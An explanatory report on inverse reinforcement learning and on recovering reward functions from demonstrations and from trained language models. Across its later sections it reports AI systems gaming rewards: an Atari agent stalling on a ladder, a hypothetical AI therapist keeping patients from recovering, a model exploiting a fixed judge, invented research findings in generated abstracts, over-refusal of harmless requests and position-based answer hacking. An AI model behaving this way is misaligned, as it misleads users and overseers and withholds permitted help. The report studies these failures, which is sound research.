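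Making the true preference weaker gives the same result for any error, however small. So under any standard noisy model, a small error in the probabilities does not guarantee a small distance for all rewards. The distance is relative, though, and in this example the woman loses only 0.04 units a day. That loss is trivial if her choices are noisy because she doesn't care much which café she visits. But the same record could come from a tired judge's sentencing decisions, where the noise could hide a preference that matters a great deal.

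Estimates of large costs are fragile in another way, because they depend on choices the demonstrator rarely makes. If a driver takes a dangerous option once in 1,000 times, the observer infers that it costs 6.9 more than the safe one. If the observer's software also mislabels 1% of the safe choices as dangerous, the recorded rate rises to 1.1% and the inferred cost falls to 4.5.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

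Skalse and Abate find that, under all the standard models of demonstrator behavior, even mild errors in the discount factor or the model of the environment can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is because potential shaping cancels over time only if the observer uses the correct discount factor.

In the cat example, the observer might believe that the discount factor is 0.51 when it is really 0.5. If she sets $v(\text{indoors}) = 0$ and $v(\text{outdoors}) = -400$, her formula gives a reward of 202.4 for going out, −196.7 for each step of staying out, −400.7 for coming in and −0.2 for staying in. With a discount factor of 0.51, this reward reproduces the cat's behaviour perfectly. With the real factor of 0.5, going out for good is worth $202.4 - 196.7 = 5.7$ and staying in for good is worth −0.4, so an agent with this reward leaves the house and never comes back. If the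 true reward is the one with $v(\text{outdoors}) = 4$, going out for good is worth −2.3, and an indoor cat's best plan is to stay in.

The same thing happens if $v$ is large enough and the observer thinks the flap always opens when it actually jams once in a hundred times. The damage grows with the size of $v$, so she could protect herself by favoring small rewards in her inference. But this adds an assumption about the demonstrator, and the assumption fails when the real stakes are large compared with the noise.

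### Mistakes that look like memory

The demonstrator can also be wrong about the environment. According to Rawat and Rust, both economics and inverse reinforcement learning assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. The formulas in this report replace those beliefs with the true transition probabilities, which is correct only if the demonstrator knows them.

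Suppose she does not, and write $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for the expectation under her beliefs. She chooses by $r(s,a) + \gamma\hat{\mathbb{E}}[v(s')]$. An observer who uses the same $v$ but the true probabilities infers

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}[v(s')] - \mathbb{E}[v(s')]\big).$$

The inferred reward now includes the effect of the false belief. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the woman who walks to the closed café, and she is 90% sure that it is open. Ignoring discounting, the observer infers that she gets 9 units of pleasure from the walk.

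The next day she knows the café is closed and stays at home. As with the guard and the locked door, what she has learned looks like a reward that depends on history, in which she enjoys walking to a closed café only the first time. The extra term in the formula changes with her beliefs, so a flexible history-dependent cost will fit that change as if it were part of her objective.

Other mistakes can also make a demonstrator's objective seem to depend on history when only his actions do. A gambler bets on red after five blacks because he thinks red is due, and the observer infers that he prefers red after black. A man who has driven to the same office for years turns towards it out of habit on a Saturday when he meant to go to the beach.

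Forgetting can also distort the inferred objective when the true objective depends on history. Suppose a demonstrator wants one A and one B in either order, and a repeated letter costs her 2 units more than a mixed pair. With $\alpha = 1$ and a perfect memory, she switches letters 88% of the time. If she instead forgets a first B 30% of the time and then picks at random, but never forgets a first A, she switches after B 77% of the time. An observer who assumes perfect memory infers that BB costs 1.2 units more than BA, while AA still costs 2 more than AB, and wrongly concludes that she minds two Bs less than two As.

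An unrestricted history-dependent cost can fit any record of behavior, so the observer cannot tell from the fit whether the demonstrator behaved as assumed. Flexible costs are therefore riskier when the demonstrator is a person than when it is a robot with a known program.

The formula for false beliefs suggests a way to separate a person's beliefs from her wants. If the observer can learn these beliefs, by asking her or by controlling what she sees, the observer can use $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ instead of $\mathbb{E}$ and the extra term disappears. Telling someone a fact also works like moving her to a second environment, because her beliefs change and her reward presumably does not. The woman stops walking to the café once she hears that it is closed. The man turns the car round when he notices where he is going, and a record that includes the U-turn is much better evidence about what he wanted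 than one that stops at the junction.

This only works for people who act on what they learn. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many that an experimenter could set up. Most people who know something about addiction would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want a machine to offer him cigarettes. One proposal is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. Steinhardt and Evans take it seriously, but someone has to decide what counts as enough thought, and Bob may have been thinking about giving up for years.

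## Using the recovered cost somewhere new

Rewards that fit the same demonstrations lead to the same behaviour where the demonstrator was working, so their differences are harmless there. But people usually want a reward to use elsewhere. A car might learn from drivers on a test track and then have to drive in a city, where two rewards that produced the same driving on the track may produce different driving. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward "disentangled" if it has the same best policy as the true reward across a whole set of environments. Most recovered rewards lack this guarantee. A powerful optimiser can also fail in the original environment, as happened when the pouring robot's new controller spilled most of the almonds.

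### Two drivers and a drain

A driver can take the coast road or the hill road. The coast road floods half the time, and she cannot find out in advance whether it is flooded. The hill road is always worth 1 to her. The table gives two rewards she might have for the coast road.

| | Driver who hates water | Driver who loves water |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road, dry | 10 | −4 |
| Coast road, flooded | −4 | 10 |
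| Coast road on average, floods half the time | 3 | 3 |
| Coast road after the council builds a drain | 10 | −4 |
| Hill road | 1 | 1 |

Before the drain, the coast road is better by 2 units under both rewards, so with the usual noise ($\alpha = 1$) both drivers take it 88% of the time. Once the road stops flooding, the first driver should always take it and the second never should. An observer whose records all date from before the drain cannot tell which driver she watched.

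Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their result covers exact optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy, and it applies even if the transition probabilities change in only one state. For any demonstrated behaviour, some pairs of rewards that fit it rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders in the new environment. The distance between such rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum on their scale. In their example, an agent moves on a grid where every step may slip diagonally. Two rewards both favour moving right when steps can slip, but become exact opposites when they can't.

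The theorem holds however small the change is, but small changes usually do little harm. If the drain cuts flooding only from 50% to 49%, the coast road is worth 3.14 to the first driver and 2.86 to the second, so both still take it. For a driver to switch to the hill road, her rewards would have to be about −98 for a dry coast road and 104 for a flooded one. The theorem allows these because it puts no limit on the size of rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that when rewards are limited in size and the demonstrator's noise follows an entropy model, a reward learned from one demonstrator loses little in any environment sufficiently close to hers.

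Skalse and Abate also prove that changing the discount factor causes the same problem, unless actions don't affect what happens next. The problem arises because potential shaping cancels at only one discount factor. This matters if we learn a reward from impatient people and give it to a machine meant to plan further ahead.

### How different is different enough?

With perfect data, demonstrations from two demonstrators in suitably different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition for this can hold even when limited data make the recovered reward unreliable.

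In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions don't affect where she goes. In the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. But the true reward with its sign reversed fits her behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, so an observer with a finite record could easily settle on it. An agent that used the reversed reward in a third environment, where actions do control the state, would seek out the wrong state.

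They therefore measure how different the environments are with an angle. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that leave behaviour there the same. If the rank condition holds, the two sets have only the constants in common, but they may still point in nearly the same direction. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between them once the constants are set aside. If each demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the recovered reward, then an agent using that reward in any environment loses at most

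$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. The bound itself is often too loose to be of practical use. With ordinary entropy it grows exponentially with the demonstrator's planning horizon, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how much of this is avoidable.

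Their experiments broadly agree with this. Two simulated demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. As the wind got stronger, the angle grew and the recovered reward worked better both in a south wind and with no wind but relabelled actions.

### Taking the means for the end

A woman always takes a key before she opens a storeroom. Opening the door is worth 10 to her, and the key is worth nothing in itself. An observer who has only seen her do both might infer that she gets 5 for taking the key and 5 for opening the door. If the key comes from a dispenser and she can't put it back, both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

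In a building where the key hangs on a hook, an agent with the second reward can take the key, hang it up and take it again. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing this forever is worth $5/(1 - 0.81) = 26.3$. Taking the key once and opening the door, which ends the task, is worth only 9.5, so the agent never opens the door.

This mistake confuses the reward of a state with its value, which includes all the reward the demonstrator expects later. Potential shaping would have subtracted the earlier reward when the agent hung up the key, but under the observer's reward the agent keeps it.

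One might expect a small amount of this confusion to do only a small amount of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can produce the worst outcome possible. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0, where the agent spends most of its time;
- an instrumental state, with a reward of −1, which the agent must pass through;
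- a goal, with a large reward $M$, which sends the agent back to the common state.

The agent can stay in either of the first two states or try to move on. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ from the common state and always succeeds from the instrumental state. The agent's objective is to maximize its average reward per step.

When $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy is always to move on. A full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 999, so the average reward per step is 9.79. The instrumental state's value is then 979 higher than the common state's, and the goal's value is 990 higher than the common state's.

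Suppose the recovered reward is $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$, where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. At $\beta = 0.02$, with the common state still at 0, the instrumental state has a recovered reward of 18.6. An agent that stays there collects 18.6 per step, while one that goes round averages just under 10. An agent maximizing the recovered reward therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest of any policy. This happens for any $\beta$ above about 0.011. Marklund and colleagues prove that it happens for every degree of confusion, however slight, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

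Marklund and colleagues also explain how a learner could end up with such a reward. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour and judge each clip partly by how promising its final state is. A learner that assumes they judge only the rewards within the clip will count that promise as reward. The researchers prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant when each clip is a single step from the same starting state and there are enough comparisons to link all the states. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

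Something similar happened in 2018 work on agents that learned Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, but the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which is consistent with the learner having confused reward with value.

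The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with low reward but high value is easy to revisit. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned to value those first successes for their own sake could keep the patient at one minute indefinitely, because a cured patient stops coming.

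### Why optimisers find the mistakes

A recovered reward can be accurate on average and still have a few bad errors. An agent that searches hard for high reward is likely to find the states whose reward is much too high and go to them.

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$, and let $\delta$ be the average error of the recovered reward over those data:

$$\delta = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big|.$$

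Suppose a policy $\pi$ visits the pair $(s,a)$ a share $d_\pi(s,a)$ of the time, and let $\kappa_\pi$ be the largest value of $d_\pi/\mu$. The recovered reward then misjudges the average reward of $\pi$ by at most $\kappa_\pi\delta$. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is best under the recovered reward and $\pi^*$ for the one that is really best. Choosing $\hat\pi$ can only be a mistake if the recovered reward overrates $\hat\pi$ or underrates $\pi^*$, so the loss per step is at most

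$$(\kappa_{\hat\pi} + \kappa_{\pi^*})\,\delta.$$

This is reassuring if both policies stay where data are plentiful. If either goes somewhere the data don't cover, $\kappa$ is infinite and a small $\delta$ guarantees nothing.

For example, suppose one recorded step in 1,000 is on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The recovered reward is correct in the ordinary lanes, where it is 1, but it gives the shoulder 50 instead of −50. The average error is only 0.1, so the recovered reward would do very well in a test on more data of the same kind. But an agent that maximises it drives on the shoulder all the time, where the true reward is 51 lower per step than in the ordinary lanes.

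Errors can mislead a strong optimiser even when they are spread uniformly over the data. If 1,000 options are equally good and our estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 3.2 on average, purely by chance. This overestimate grows with the number of options.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists a paper on this problem, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the loss compared with the best policy. Two other questions in the agenda are how the damage depends on how hard the agent optimises, and whether there are safer ways to use a reward whose error we can bound.

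Guarantees for transfer usually assume adequate coverage. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment and use recorded transitions from another to plan there. Their assumptions include a limit on a ratio like $\kappa$ for the best policy in the new environment. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the reward carry over into the plan. Under their assumptions, solving for the reward and the plan together cancels the largest part of this effect. A test in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the comparison. But no method of estimation can make up for missing data about places that neither dataset covers.

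### Caution over every reward that fits

An agent can consider all the rewards that fit the data and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. For example, after the council builds its drain, an agent might serve one of the two drivers without knowing which. Taking the coast road would lose 5 if the driver loves water, and taking the hill road would lose 9 if the driver hates water. Always taking the coast road is therefore safer than always taking the hill road, but taking the coast road 64% of the time reduces the expected loss to at most 3.2 for either driver.

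Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, tested this kind of caution on a simpler question, how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. They simulated a person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others, and gave their algorithm one demonstration and five comparisons. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. Across the rewards that fit the feedback, this value ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could give an error of up to 1.64.

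The method also reports its worst case, which is probably its most useful feature. Here the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine even which way Alice would rather steer. A user who sees this knows to collect more feedback. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only this kind of question, and choosing a whole policy cautiously is generally hard to compute.

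The cautious agent also needs a limit on how large rewards can be. The old records fit any driver whose reward is $3 + x$ for a dry coast road and $3 - x$ for a flooded one. If $x$ can be any number, both roads have an unlimited worst-case loss, and the method can't recommend either one. If $x$ lies between $-X$ and $X$, with $X$ above 2, the agent takes the coast road with probability $\tfrac12 + 1/X$. Its choice therefore gets closer to a coin toss as we allow more extreme rewards.

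*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* describes worst-case methods as potentially too conservative and proposes minimising the average loss over the compatible rewards. Because a policy's expected total is linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. For the driver, if positive and negative values of $x$ are equally plausible, the average reward for the coast road is 3 whether or not it floods. The agent therefore always takes it, which is a poor result for a driver who loves water. The average also depends on the prior, which the data cannot determine.

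### Staying close to what the demonstrator did

An agent can also avoid places where the reward may be wrong by not straying far from familiar behaviour. The soft-control objective that Hao and colleagues use includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference is the demonstrator's own policy, then in a single choice with no later consequences the agent follows

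$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On the motorway, the demonstrator uses the hard shoulder 0.1% of the time, but the recovered reward wrongly rates it 49 units better than the road. The agent uses the shoulder 12% of the time at $\tau = 10$ and about 1% at $\tau = 20$. But at $\tau = 20$ the reward also has little effect on the agent's other choices. If the demonstrator uses two lanes equally often, and one is really better by 1 unit, the agent picks the better lane only 51% of the time.

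The extreme version is to copy the demonstrator's policy without learning a reward. Villin and colleagues compared this with reward learning in random problems with 20 states and five actions, giving each method 100 demonstrations. The table shows each method's largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments. In one test, the environments available for demonstrations differed from each other about equally, and in the other, some were much more unusual than others.

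| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learned reward, all environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, copying did better than learning a reward and planning with it, even though a learned reward is supposed to transfer. This comparison tests copying rather than the penalty, but it is decent evidence that a poorly identified reward can be worse than none. When the demonstrations came from several environments, the learned rewards did better, in one case by a wide margin.

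Staying close to the demonstrated behaviour also gives up much of what people want from a reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives the example of a chess program that imitates strong players. It might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play, but to outclass them with new strategies, it has to pursue winning, or something very like it. Familiar behaviour can also be pointless in a new place, as when someone copying the woman with the key fetches it even though the storeroom is already open.

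### Choosing what to ask

Villin and colleagues got their best results by letting the algorithm choose the environment for each demonstration. In a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes the algorithm chose gave as small a worst-case loss as 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn.

The method often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of open space, the demonstrator wanders at random. Her wandering shows that she doesn't care which open square she is in, so whatever she wants must be behind the walls.

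They prove that, with this kind of selection, the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstrations. The proof covers a version of the method that first tries every environment in turn. In the experiments, this version did slightly worse than the one that chooses environments from the start. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the demonstrator's noise level.

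In a new environment, a further loss can remain however many demonstrations the observer sees, because some aspects of the reward may matter there but have no effect on behaviour in any of the available environments. For example, if every available coast road floods exactly half the time, the observer can watch the driver on all of them and still not know whether she likes water.

It would be quicker to ask her to compare a dry drive with a wet one, since that one answer would separate the two rewards. Comparisons can mislead, though, because people tend to judge a situation by what it leads to. If you ask the woman at the storeroom whether she would rather have the key, she will say yes, and a learner may conclude that she values the key for its own sake. A better question is whether she would bother to fetch it if the door were already open.

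## Inferring objectives from text and from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. An observer can therefore treat the model as a demonstrator whose actions are tokens.

Text is a special case because the state already contains the history. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written since, with each new token added to the end. A reward that depends on history is therefore memoryless in this state. For example, penalising a model for repeating itself doesn't require a reward machine, because the earlier sentence is still in the state and can be compared with the new one.

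The environment is also deterministic and the observer knows exactly how it works, so chance outcomes don't complicate the inference. If she can run the model, she can get the probability of every possible next token after any text she chooses, which no observer can do for the actions of a driver or a mouse.

The drawback is the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token replies, and each leads to a different state. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state helped in some memoryless problems, but it rules out no candidate rewards here, because the state includes the last token.

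### Reading a reward from two models

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning on a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the same model before this stage of training. The trained model $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

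where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of Boltzmann choice). Let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The best model makes that divergence zero, so

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

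Taking logarithms gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the trained model is four times as likely as the reference to write one response. The first term is then $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.139$. If the trained model is half as likely as the reference to write another response to the same prompt, its reward is 0.208 lower than that of the first. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt but differs between prompts, so the observer cannot tell whether a good answer about cooking had a higher reward than a good answer about medicine.

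*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this formula in the other direction, to train models. It replaces the reward with the log ratio in a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels and training needs no separate reward model.

### A missing reference and unfinished training

An observer who doesn't have the reference model can rank two replies in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model gives reply A 40% of the time and reply B 1% of the time, and the trained model gives A 40% and B 4%. By the formula, B is worth 0.139 more than A. An observer who sees only the trained model, and assumes that both replies were equally likely before training, concludes that A is worth 0.23 more than B, because she attributes to the reward a difference that came from earlier training.

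If the reference model can be anything, any reward $r$ fits the trained model $\pi$, because a reference proportional to $\pi\,e^{-r/\beta}$ would have produced $\pi$ under $r$. Similarly, if a model is trained in one stage with reward $r_1$ and penalty $\beta_1$ and then in another with $r_2$ and $\beta_2$, comparing the final model with the original model gives only the sum $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$.

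The formula also assumes that training has converged. At the start the two models are identical, so every log ratio is zero whatever the reward. If all the log ratios grew in proportion during training, stopping early would only make the scale wrong. But reinforcement learning usually uses responses that the model produces, so the model learns least about the ones it rarely produces. Suppose the reference model produces a response once in a billion times, and its reward is 1 higher than that of an ordinary response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a fully trained model would produce it about 22,000 times as often, or once in 45,000 responses. If training samples 100,000 responses in total, this one will probably never be among them, and its log ratio may stay close to zero.

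*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that when a language model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, its log-ratio rewards depend on the exact tokens in a response as well as on its meaning. Training can lower the reward of a response that means much the same as one people preferred, if the two share few tokens. An observer who reads the log ratios may then conclude that the model's objective penalizes an idea, when training has only lowered the reward for one wording of it.

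### Rewards for single tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is a sum over tokens. It is tempting to read each term as that token's reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that the term for token $a$ after text $s$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the text with the token added and $V$ is the value under the penalised objective. This is the reward plus potential shaping, so the rewards of single tokens stay undetermined even when the total for the response is known up to a constant.

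The terms can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons between whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The log ratios changed mainly at the altered words. This is one example, but it suggests that the model had learned to locate errors within a summary, even though the comparisons it was trained on didn't mark them.

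As with the two letters, though, the log ratios do not show whether the penalty falls at the wrong word or at the end of the summary.

### Recovering a known training objective

Researchers test recovery by training a model on a known reward and then trying to infer that reward from the model's responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR³* with Llama-2-7B and five existing reward models. They taught a network to pick out the trained model's response when it was mixed with four from the original model. The ideal scores for this task equal the log ratios up to a constant for each prompt, so the researchers don't have to estimate $Z$.

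The recovered scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward, and agreed with it on which of two responses was better 84 to 88% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 in all five cases, but only one reaches that.) Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the first trained model 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. This is much better than many adversarial methods do with a frozen reward. However, the new model started from the same original model and was trained with the same settings, so it had little opportunity to reach responses that the reward scores wrongly.

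Beigi and colleagues accept that other rewards would explain the same change in behaviour. They want to find bad habits that training has encouraged, such as padding answers to make them longer. They split the recovered reward into features and look for those unusually active in responses known to exploit the reward. Penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The search needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the habit, so it is less useful against a habit that nobody has noticed.

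Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text better for larger models. Size made little difference on a second task, helpfulness, where the recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's 72.5% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 72.9% at 8 billion.

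Their best evidence about ambiguity comes from adding the data in five rounds. When they trained a model on the average reward after the first round, it avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off abruptly. When they used the average reward from the second round or later, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent.

*The Alignment Auditor* also treats the narrowing of the distribution from round to round as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. This is only partly right, because the distribution covers only weighted sums of fixed features and can become very narrow around a wrong reward. The paper reports a much narrower distribution after five rounds than after one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive together or in stages, so the difference must come from extra data or from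 the approximation.

The same research group had begun with a simpler method. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to be less toxic, then looked for a reward that scores the trained model's output above the original's. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy, but this measures agreement with toxicity labels, not with the training reward. The method also pairs non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original, so the recovered reward might mainly reflect toxicity even if training had also changed something else, such as the length of replies.

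Retraining on the recovered reward gave mixed evidence. In the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. In the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original. The larger model's close match is weak evidence because the original reward had hardly changed its behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but differed in size and emphasis. Some mainly punished toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a user can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward the model's developers used.

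### Learning rewards from written examples

Another use of these methods is to learn from examples, written by people or stronger models, what makes writing good. The ordinary approach is imitation, which trains a model to predict each token of the examples. The model can then drift, because one bad token leaves it continuing a text that no demonstrator wrote. If it goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token and never recovers, about 5 of the first 100 tokens will be bad on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly cites a bound on the loss from imitation that grows with the square of the text's length.

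In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) instead train a second language model as a judge. It estimates the probability that an answer came from the examples, which contain final answers but no reasoning. That probability is the first model's only reward. The table shows average scores on new problems, using the best judge for each task. The exact reward comes from a program that checks the answer.

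| Task | Imitation | Learned reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Work out a molecule's formula from its structure | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

Imitation fails at multiplication because it teaches the model to write the product directly. A model trained with a reward can learn that working through the steps helps. Imitation did much better on the molecule task, perhaps because that task needs less reasoning. The learned reward also had the advantage of longer training than the exact one.

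These results show that a judge can guide a model to correct answers, but not that it provides a lasting statement of the objective. As the multiplication model improved, the judge's ability to tell the model's answers from the examples fell towards chance, as happens with GAIL's discriminator. However, the judge still tended to give lower scores to answers with larger errors.

Keeping the judge fixed can be worse. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for writing abstracts that a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly classified as real biomedical ones. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. This did not happen when the judge kept learning.

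Their most realistic test used abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Biomedical researchers saw a real abstract next to a generated one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the best of three frontier models. The generated abstracts included preliminary findings, which the model must have invented, because it was given only the proposal's title. Real applicants presumably report findings because they have some, but the judge could not check whether findings were real, so it learned to reward abstracts that sounded as if they came from such applicants.

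In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use a reward that people can inspect. It depends on eight features of a response, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They learned the reward from replies that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and for children, and used it to train a small model. Another language model compared the small model's replies before and after this training.

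| Training | Preferred, 4,000 examples | Preferred, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With many examples, the learned reward works best when applied after imitation. Simply maximising helpfulness and harmlessness after imitation lowered the figure to 73.8%, so the examples contained information about how to balance the features.

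Inverse reinforcement learning can also be a small addition to imitation. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

over the examples. The last term is ordinary imitation. The large bracket is, apart from its scale, the formula of Cao and colleagues for the reward, so the extra term favours small rewards. With T5 and PaLM 2 models, this gave modest gains in summarising, translation and mathematics, and noticeably more varied output. It also reduced overfitting on small datasets.

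The rewards were somewhat correlated with quality. In a version that also learned from some of the model's own output, the rank correlation between a summary's total reward and its overlap with a human-written summary was 0.64. The correlation was 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. It was close to zero for rewards read in the same way from models trained by plain imitation.

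That last result is a reason to be cautious about "endogenous rewards". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which can be computed from the model's raw scores for tokens. The proof assumes that the training text is close to optimal. Without discounting, the rewards for a response add up to the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt. A common phrase therefore scores higher than an unusual one, whether or not it is better.

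### Behaviour outside training

Even a perfectly recovered training reward may not predict what a model does in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Collecting the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward in training, so researchers could not tell from the reward which goal the agent would follow. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

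*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) deliberately produces the same failure in language models. The correct option in its training questions is always A, and the models learn to choose by position. Suppose an observer tests such a model on a question whose correct option is C. The reference model picks A 20% of the time and C 40%, while the trained model picks A 80% and C 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio formula gives A a reward 0.28 higher than C. This is a wrong estimate of the training reward, which was for correct answers, but an accurate and useful description of how training changed the model's behaviour.

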